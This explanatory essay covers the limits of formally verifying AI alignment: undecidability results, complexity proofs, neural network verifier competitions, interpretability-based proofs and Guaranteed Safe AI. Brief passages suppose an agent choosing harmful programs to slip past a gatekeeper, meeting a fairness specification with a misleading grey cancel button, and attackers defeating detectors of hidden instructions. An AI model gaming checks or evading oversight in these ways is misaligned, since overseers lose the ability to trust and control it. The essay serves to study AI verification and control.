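Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Suppose that one could, and call it H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always correctly returns "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer can then write a program D that takes the text of another program and uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "stops" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When the programmer runs D on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

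### From halting to misbehaviour

Suppose someone sells the company a universal alignment checker. It reads the code of any AI system and always returns a correct verdict, where "unsafe" means that the system will at some point delete the customer database. An engineer has a program T and an input I, and wants to know whether T ever stops. She writes an agent with two instructions:

1. Run T on I in a sealed simulation that cannot affect anything outside it.
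2. Delete the customer database.

Suppose a checker could correctly decide, from any agent's code, whether the agent is safe. Someone who wanted to know whether a program T stops on a given input could write an agent that simulates T on that input and then does something unsafe. The agent reaches the unsafe step only if T stops, so a verdict of "unsafe" would mean that T stops, and "safe" would mean that it runs forever. This would work for any program and input, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no such checker can exist.

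In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property. (If it lacks the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" swapped.) Some other program, Q, must lack it. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that silently runs T on I and, if T stops, then behaves exactly like Q. This new program has the property if T runs forever and lacks it if T stops, so an algorithm that could always tell which programs have the property could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

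However people define alignment, it presumably depends on behaviour, and some systems are aligned and others are not, so Rice's theorem applies to it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines or contains a delete command, which a checker can settle by reading.

### One method for all programs, or one proof about one program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known use of this reasoning in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which the peer-reviewed Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2021. They take the two-instruction construction, replace the database deletion with an operation that harms humans, and prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. They conclude that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than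 the best human minds.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that superintelligence cannot be contained. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, although no method can predict every program. Likewise, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that considers advanced AI uncontrollable, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs".

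People can sometimes solve part of a problem even though no general method can solve all of it. One of the undecidable problems that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, the busy beaver problem, is to find which simple computer of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, the best known machine with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines of that size were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that used different arguments for different machines.

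Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about arbitrary programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so predicting it would require predicting every program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a capable system would choose programs likely to finish and be useful. This reply is weaker for the company's coding agents, which constantly write and run new programs.

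But the proof also assumes that the system can perform a harmful operation. An engineer can remove one such operation by cutting off the agents' access to the customer database, which works whatever programs the agents write. She cannot prevent all harm this way, because an agent can harm someone just by writing bad advice that a person follows.

### What a certificate can establish

Pérez-Acle's preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that a checker cannot recognise every safe program, however long it runs, even if it doesn't have to judge every program. He considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads each program's code and approves or rejects it. Every approval or rejection must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

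For a rule such as "never delete the database", every program that breaks the rule has a certificate, namely the number of steps it takes to delete the database. The gatekeeper can check the certificate by running the program for that many steps. If every safe program also had a certificate, the gatekeeper could search for both kinds at once and would always find one. It would then be a universal checker, which is impossible.

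Other rules are harder still. One rule might require a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If the report from one run is longer so far, the program may be leaking the secret, or the other run may just be slower. Another rule might require a program to eventually answer every customer. Answering today's customers doesn't prove that it will answer tomorrow's, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get a reply. Pérez-Acle proves that, for both rules, not every compliant program can have a certificate, and not every violating program can have one either.

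The difficulty can arise even in a short, clear program. One of his examples, which a reviewer could read in a minute, goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 but have been unable to prove or disprove it.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will never approve. The program searches for a certificate that would make the gatekeeper approve it, and deletes the database if it finds one. If the gatekeeper is sound, no such certificate exists, because the program would eventually find it and delete the database. The search therefore never ends, and the program does no harm. He built such programs for four simple gatekeepers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than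 its gatekeeper.

This limit is less damaging than it looks, because the argument in the last paragraph proves the program safe to anyone who already trusts the gatekeeper. People could therefore add the program to the approved list. The enlarged gatekeeper would then fail to approve some other program of the same kind, so the list would never be complete. But nobody has identified a useful program that must be missing from it.

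Pérez-Acle also measured how often such trouble arises by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length. Running them for 128 steps missed none, excluding programs whose true status he could not determine. He describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but less so about a capable agent trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, because the agent would not choose its programs at random.

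### Finite machines

Turing's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, and no real computer has either. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it runs for 2^m steps without further input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it will only repeat itself. A checker can therefore determine everything the machine will ever do by watching it for that long.

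The obstacle is then the amount of computation required. For a program that uses only 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, 2^m is about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose that programs may run for an hour and a checker always gives a verdict within a minute. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the verdict is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about as long as the program is allowed to run.

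With an hour's limit, though, that is not much of an obstacle, because the company can run each program for an hour on a machine that blocks the forbidden operation. Checking the agent itself is much harder because people can send it any of an enormous number of messages.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues work through that case in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a version of which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They accept that no method can decide for every AI whether it is aligned, and propose that designers build systems that are guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network already stops, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. If the input is L bits long, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs and judge each output.

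A message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^8,000 possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues call a problem of this size decidable but intractable, and suggest that designers aim for something nearer 2^80 possibilities. Even then, a million processors each making a billion checks a second would need 38 years to check them all.

They also claim that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment and other properties decidable. That is true only if the inputs are also limited. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs a program T for n steps, and misbehaves if T has stopped by then. The first program always finishes, but it behaves well on every number only if T runs forever, so deciding whether it is safe would again solve the halting problem. Their worked example is sound because it fixes the length of the input.

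Agents reintroduce the problem because the program around the language model can keep calling it indefinitely, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that the counter makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned.

Their most practical suggestion is to check each output instead of verifying the model. A second program, which they call a judge, replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. For example, if the company's judge discarded every change that alters a test file, no such change would get through, whatever the model had learned. This works only if somebody can write the judge. Großmann cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), who found that software for detecting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads did little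 better than chance when attackers manipulated the context. A judge that sees one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several.

### How hard is the worst case?

*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint by Jasper Yao, proves that deciding whether a finite system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly given a certificate, such as an input that causes harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

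The proof starts from a logical formula whose variables are each true or false. Yao constructs a system that reads values for the variables and behaves safely whenever they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all possible values, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. This step is sound, and it shows that checking some systems probably takes a very large amount of computation.

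Yao then claims that the result also holds for systems that are allowed a few errors, but the theorem covers only error rates below the smallest nonzero rate possible. If all inputs count equally and each is 100 bits long, a system that fails on a single input has an error rate of 1 in 2^100, so allowing less than that means allowing no errors. Yao nevertheless argues that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but that range shrinks as systems get larger. One in a billion is below the smallest possible error rate only for inputs of fewer than 30 bits, and a computer can try all of those. For longer inputs, an evaluator who accepted 95% confidence could use the three billion random tests that the rule of three requires, a number that doesn't grow with the size of the system.

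In another theorem, Yao claims that robustly safe neural networks have "measure zero", so that a randomly chosen network has no chance of being robustly safe. The theorem cannot be true in general. If inputs are bounded, a network that refuses every request by a wide margin will still refuse everything after small changes to its parameters, so there is a region of safe networks around it. Yao's own simulation also fits poorly with the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%, although these policies were simpler than the networks in the theorem.

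The preprint justifies its focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI would seek out dangerous situations. A capable AI might do this, which would make rare failures more common. But the theorem is about systems whose structure makes them hard to check, and seeking out dangerous inputs does not mean that an AI has such a structure.

### One machine and every possible machine

In his 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that finiteness does not help, because of a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, such as "every account that can read the customer database belongs to an employee". A program can check this statement for the company's actual accounts by going through the list. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order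 statement, whether it holds for all possible finite lists of objects.

His proof also uses the halting problem. A table can record a program's run, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A first-order sentence can require that the first row is the starting state, that each later row follows from the one above by the program's rules, and that the program stops in some row. A finite table that satisfies this sentence exists only if the program stops. A method that could always determine whether some finite table satisfies a given sentence would therefore solve the halting problem.

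The theorem is correct, but the company needs a guarantee only for the machines in its data centre, or perhaps for any it could afford to buy, not for every finite machine that could exist. Gumbau Mezquita himself proves that checking a single fixed machine is decidable. He replies to Melo and colleagues that an AI which modifies itself could turn into any of infinitely many others, but that argument is about whether a verdict still holds after the AI changes. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't rule out proving one particular statement for all finite machines, just as Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program.

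He adds that checking even one finite machine can be intractable, and compares it to chess, which is finite but far too large to search completely. This conclusion assumes that requirements for advanced AI need an especially expressive logical language, which is true of some requirements but not of many useful ones. For example, whether an agent's account can reach the customer database through any chain of permissions is a question about reachability, and he places the language that expresses it in the tractable class.

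His argument from Kurt Gödel's work contains a mistake. He claims that anyone choosing a logical framework for reasoning about advanced AI faces a dilemma. First-order logic has a complete proof system but, he writes, "does not contain PA" (Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers). Second-order logic, which can also make statements about all sets of objects, can in his account describe the natural numbers but has no complete proof system. However, PA is a first-order theory, because all its axioms, including the infinitely many that express the principle of induction, are first-order sentences.

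First-order logic cannot rule out every unintended interpretation of those axioms. They fit the ordinary numbers, but they also fit systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gumbau Mezquita appears to confuse the axioms with the system of numbers they are meant to describe, since he uses "PA" for both.

Correcting this removes the dilemma, but the limit he wants to establish remains. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic, and can be listed by an algorithm, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it. This applies directly to the first-order version. Any such set of axioms therefore leaves some true statements about the safety of programs without a proof. The theorem does not imply that the safety of the company's agents is one of them.

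### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, combines these obstacles into a trilemma in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*. She argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two of these properties are possible together. An exhaustive solver can be sound and complete but may take exponential time. A verifier that calculates safe limits over a restricted range of inputs can be sound and fast, but it cannot certify the system outside that range. A verifier that approves everything is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but it is unsound.

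Agarwal supports the trilemma with two theorems. One shows that sound and complete verification cannot be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem. She notes that current language models are not strictly such systems, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For them she relies on other researchers' proof that checking properties of neural networks is NP-complete. This means no efficient method can be right about all networks unless every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which few computer scientists believe.

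The other theorem is statistical, and she illustrates it with a tiny system. The system takes a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed parameter θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05.

Suppose a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time, so the verifier must give them the same verdict. If it approves both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete. More generally, n inputs leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems might lie inside it. Agarwal concludes that any sound and tractable verifier must be incomplete.

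But anyone who can read θ can tell whether the system is aligned by comparing θ with 0.05. That comparison is sound, complete and easily tractable. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, yet her proof lets it use only the outputs it observes. Even with outputs alone, the verifier in her example could have chosen a better input, 0.05, because the boundary is known in advance. On that input, the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. Only a system with θ at exactly 0.05 would remain in doubt.

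She also maintains that the statistical barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems turned out to be easy, but this is wrong for a verifier that can read the network. With an efficient method for solving those problems, the verifier could check a suitable specification on every input by calculating from the parameters, without trying the inputs one at a time. Her statistical theorem is about black-box testing, where it supports what Santos-Grueiro proved about test results that fit more than one hypothesis.

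The trilemma does not depend on that result, however. Her other theorem is enough, because if sound and complete verification cannot be tractable, no verifier has all three properties. The trilemma therefore holds for verifiers that must handle every network, assuming that NP-complete problems are hard.

Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 across a square of inputs, and applied a sound, fast verifier to larger and larger parts of the square. The verifier certified up to 49% of the area but could not certify 64% or more. She takes this to confirm the trilemma. It may, but the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it might have violated the requirement somewhere in the larger regions. If it did, no sound verifier could have certified them.

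### Who checks the checker?

The word "unverifiability" comes from an argument that depends much less on Turing. Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016 preprint, published in a journal in 2017) lists Rice's theorem among several obstacles, but its main argument is a regress. People can trust a proof only as far as they trust whoever or whatever checked it. That checker might be faulty, so something has to check it too, and so on without end. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and observes that the last checker is usually a person, whose workings nobody can verify.

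This regress rules out absolute certainty about anything, including the multiplication Cole performed on his blackboard. Yampolskiy accepts that further checking can raise confidence, limited only by the resources people are willing to spend. The regress matters less when each checker is simpler than the thing it checks. A proof checker can be short enough for several people to read, even if the proof is millions of lines long. The problem is more serious when the checker is another large AI system, which may be as hard to understand as the one it supervises.

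### Checkers that may decline

The results that hold up are about checkers that must handle every possible AI system, and no algorithm can judge all of them correctly. Any checker that never approves an unsafe system will fail to approve some safe ones, and even some finite systems would probably take too much computation to check. These results don't prevent the company from approving only the systems it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

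Pérez-Acle states exactly when this works. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must approve and no forbidden one, but the list can leave out any other safe programs. He points to a verifier in Linux that admits extensions to the operating system's core only if it can prove them safe. How many safe programs a gatekeeper rejects depends on its rule. In his experiments with very small machines, a rule that approved only those with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

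If the gatekeeper cannot prove that a program will finish, a coding agent can often rewrite it with a fixed limit on every loop. Turing's and Rice's theorems limit what a checker can decide about arbitrary programs, but they place no comparable limit on programs written to be easy to check. CSER and Melo et al. recommend the same approach for AI systems, with designers starting from components they can prove things about. Developers do not currently build large language models this way, because training sets the parameters without regard to how easy the resulting model is to prove things about. Developers would also need a precise specification to prove that the system meets, and the company still has none for treating customers fairly.

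## What can be proved about real AI systems?

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so researchers can prove facts about it even though training isn't designed to make this possible. They have proved thousands of facts about particular networks, but most are much narrower than alignment. A typical one is that slightly altering a certain photograph will not change the label a network gives it. These proofs are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand.

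### Verifying a network with two units

Many networks consist largely of units that apply a function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and returns 0 otherwise. A network with two such units might calculate

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for inputs x between 0 and 2. Up to x = 1 the second term is 0, so the output equals x. Beyond that the output is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The true range of outputs is therefore 0 to 1. Suppose the specification is that the output stays below 1.5.

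The simplest verifier calculates a range for each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. As with x + x − x, the method is sound but incomplete. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier cannot certify this network, even though the network meets the specification. An output of 2 would require the first term to be 2 while the second was 0, and no x does both.

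The verifier can improve the result by splitting the input range. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and the calculated range is 0 to 1, which is good enough. For x between 1 and 2, the first term can be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so the upper limit is still 2 and the verifier has to split again. In this half, a piece of width w has an upper limit of 1 + w. Three pieces of width one third lower the limit to 1.33 and complete the proof, with four pieces in all.

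A better verifier splits at the point where a unit switches on, which leaves only two cases. Between 1 and 2, both units pass on their inputs unchanged, so the verifier can cancel x algebraically and get exactly 1.

The best tools can often avoid splitting by using straight lines as limits. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is never less than x − 1, so f(x) is never more than x − (x − 1) = 1 anywhere in the range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of such lines throughout a network to make the limits as tight as it can, then splits the problem where they are still too loose. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* says that methods based on approximate ranges can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

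### Why the number of cases explodes

If n units can each be on or off, there are up to 2^n combinations. ACAS Xu, a set of experimental networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, is a standard test for verifiers. Each network has 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Splitting the inputs takes less work here, because there are only five of them, and cutting each range into ten gives 100,000 pieces. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so even halving each range would give 2^3,072 pieces.

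Verifiers usually have to check far fewer cases than this. In the two-unit network, x is never negative, so the first unit is always on and only the second can switch. When the input can vary only slightly, most units in a large network also stay on or stay off throughout.

Verifiers cannot rely on this for every network because, as Agarwal noted, checking properties of neural networks is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in *Reluplex* (2017) for checking whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a simple specification. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why the problem is hard by encoding logic puzzles in networks.

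A solution to a puzzle of this kind is a set of true or false values that satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network also has to rule out values between 0 and 1, which it can do with ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), because this is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network can total the clause results and the variable results separately, and an input that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether such an input exists could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

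The known results are worse for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind that reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. At each position in the text, an ordinary transformer combines information from many other positions, while the simplified kind uses only the position with the highest score. The paper proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, the time required grows doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer, like 2^(2^n).

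The proof relies on transformers that can count. A small transformer can be built to accept only texts that list the four-digit binary numbers in order, from 0000 to 1111, by comparing each number with the one before it. The shortest text it accepts therefore contains 16 numbers. With 40 digits instead of four, the transformer is only modestly larger, but the shortest text contains about a trillion numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend the construction so that the shortest accepted text is at least 2^(2^n) long, so a verifier may have to reason about texts of that length before it can rule out that the transformer accepts any text.

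Deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts is equally hard. The company might want to know this whenever it replaces the model behind its agents.

These theorems allow texts of unlimited length, which no real model can read. If the company limits messages to 1,000 characters, a harmful message is a short certificate, and the problem returns to the difficulty that Katz and colleagues identified, which is still too hard in the worst case. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that practical verification of transformers remains "largely out of reach", but they suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters and may be easier to verify.

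### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the specification held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Competitors proposed many of the problems and voted on which sets to include, so the 94% does not measure how often a verifier would succeed on networks from outside the competition.

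The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier. The 18 problems about it concerned small changes to particular photographs, affecting anything from one pixel to the whole picture. A proof of this kind covers an enormous number of altered images, but all are close to one original, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

Verifiers can prove broader properties only for much smaller networks. In one benchmark, the networks are meant to certify that a control system will stay safe, and the specification has to hold in every state within stated limits. Those networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses two transformers that classify small images, each with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 14 million times larger. The two transformers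 classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Other specifications require that a network's predictions for a power grid respect the grid's physical limits, or that a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life rises or falls as it should when sensor readings change. These properties are useful to know, and engineers can write them as inequalities.

The benchmark closest to the company's concerns is safeNLP, which includes the problem of getting chatbots to admit that they are not human. It uses a collection of questions such as "are you a robot?" and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model converts each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove that a small network would recognise every point in a box around those lists as a question of this kind.

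The guarantee covers infinitely many points, but only for the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A customer could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't show that the chatbot will answer truthfully once the network has recognised the question.

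Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs on which ordinary networks score well above 90%. Verifiers could prove that its answer was correct and stable under tiny changes for 66.0% of the images. For another network, which had to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

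A network's design can also make a proof harder. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites networks so that they give the same outputs but are harder to verify. A developer could therefore make a safe network practically impossible to certify, and ordinary training may do something similar by accident.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong verdict or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool did so 955 times, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but they have no equally simple check when a tool reports that a specification holds. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created over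 two months using Claude. The organisers recorded no wrong verdicts against it, but users might hesitate to trust a verifier written largely by an AI system unless they had read its code.

### Using an understanding of the network to shorten the proof

General-purpose verifiers work without information about what a network's parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding those parts would let researchers write shorter proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Because there are only 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, they could also test every input to find each transformer's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

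They then examined how the transformers worked. Each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

This explanation lets a proof skip most of the inputs. The transformer's output depends on a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so the researchers could show that if it is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied inputs that combine them. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and reusing intermediate results saves much more work. To shorten the proof further, they grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed that the most damaging one was always present.

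| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for tightening the limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee also covers the whole range of inputs, unlike the proofs about particular photographs. But it is about average accuracy on a trivial task, and a guarantee of 95.3% would allow up to 9,400 bad changes among the company's 200,000 a day.

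The main obstacle to extending the method is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, which is internal activity in a transformer that seems to have no function anyone can describe. The noise does little harm in practice because the small errors it causes partly cancel out. But a proof has to cover the case where the errors combine in the worst possible way, unless someone can rule that out, and the guaranteed accuracy can then fall almost to zero.

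People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activity in all its layers as a combination of simpler features. A single procedure could then turn the features into a proof for any model with a crosscoder. The proof follows the difference between the model's real activity and the crosscoder's description from layer to layer:

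error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of 20 layers, an error entering the first layer could grow by a factor of 3.5 billion by the end of the last.

The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They obtained meaningful limits for some individual layers but none for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from features that affect one another, which they reduced by training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate in each unit. In one layer, the dominant features alone then preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, up from 10%. That makes the description easier to use in a proof, but the proof is still far from guaranteeing anything about the stories.

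### Why nobody has to read the proof

People can have a machine check a formal proof. In a language such as Lean or Isabelle, each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small program called a kernel checks every step, however long the proof is.

The best-known example in software is seL4, a program that controls which other programs on a computer can use which parts of its memory. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its verification in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The program had 8,700 lines of C code. Its specification had about 4,900 lines, and the proof that the code met the specification had about 200,000. The project took about 20 person-years, including building the tools.

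A person reading 300 lines an hour, the pace of the careful reviewer in the Bun example, would need about four months of full-time work to read the seL4 proof and about two days to read the specification. Two days is optimistic because specifications are denser than ordinary code, but a person could certainly read the specification.

The proof was also 23 times as long as the code. At that ratio, the million lines that Claude wrote for Bun would need 23 million lines of proof. People could not write that much in a reasonable time, but an AI system might, and people would not need to read what it wrote.

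On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. If one specialist needed a month to referee each manuscript, she would take 60 years to referee them all. When a result has a Lean proof, she can let Lean's kernel check the argument and spend her time on the definitions and the statement of the theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

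People who read only a theorem's statement still have to read it carefully. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose an agent writes banking software and proves that the balance minus the withdrawals is never less than zero. If the amounts are natural numbers, the theorem holds for every account, including overdrawn ones. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a hurried reader might wrongly conclude that the software prevents overdrafts.

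The assumptions behind a proof matter as much as the statement it proves. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of lower-level code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler, but a faulty chip could still break the guarantee. Neural networks raise a similar problem because many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers. If an output is extremely close to the permitted limit, a network could satisfy the specification in exact arithmetic but violate it on a particular machine.

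### What nobody knows how to write down

The company's engineers could state many useful requirements formally, such as that no change may alter a test file or that no payment may exceed its invoice. Treating customers fairly is much harder to express. An engineer might specify that cancelling a subscription takes at most two clicks, but an agent could comply and still put the button in pale grey at the bottom of a long page. If she added requirements about colour and position, the agent could give the button a misleading label.

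Each new clause closes a loophole, but it also lengthens the document that people have to read and understand, which weakens the main advantage of proof. A specification with 100,000 lines of rules about fairness would be about as hard to review as the code, and its clauses might conflict in unexpected ways.

No one has formally defined "matches human values", partly because people disagree about values. Even one person could not list every situation in which her own values apply, or define words such as "misleading" precisely enough for a machine to check.

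Engineers can sometimes avoid specifying a difficult component by proving something about a larger system that contains it. If they prove that a program does what its users need, they don't have to trust a separate definition of the programming language, because any mistake in it that mattered would have made the proof fail. This helps when the larger system is easier to specify than the component. For alignment, the larger system includes the users, so engineers would still have to specify what is good for them, which is the difficulty they were trying to avoid.

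A proof about the effects of an action also needs a model of the world. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether a network controlling a small drone can keep it stable. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark's designers represent the drone's physics with another small network, trained to approximate it. A proof therefore shows only that the controller would stabilise the approximate drone. Whether it would stabilise a real drone in a crosswind depends on how accurate the approximation is, which has to be measured.

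In another benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier can cover every image that the second network would generate within the chosen limits. If a real camera captures fresh snow, and the second network never generates snow, the proof does not apply.

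In both cases a smaller inductive problem remains. Engineers no longer have to infer from examples how the controller will respond to each state, but they must still infer that their model of the drone or the taxiway is accurate. This can be an improvement, because people have tested the laws of motion far more thoroughly than any new controller, but they have no comparable model of how a customer will react to a web page.

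### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made these requirements explicit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose building an AI system around a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

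For the company, the world model might describe its accounts, permissions and data flows. The specification might forbid any sequence of actions that sends a customer's record to someone without permission to see it. Each agent would have to submit a proof with every change to the relevant code, and a small program would reject any change whose proof failed. If checking a proof took ten seconds, 24 computers could check 200,000 changes a day, which would otherwise take 6,250 human reviewers.

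Nobody would have to verify the language model itself, as with the judge that Melo and colleagues suggest. The program could reject safe changes when the agent cannot find a proof, like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, so Rice's theorem and Agarwal's trilemma would not rule it out.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated to capture in symbols. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, someone would need a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have, along with accurate measurements of the particular situation. Dickson doubts that AI will soon fill these gaps, and argues that the most frightening threats often depend on such complicated systems.

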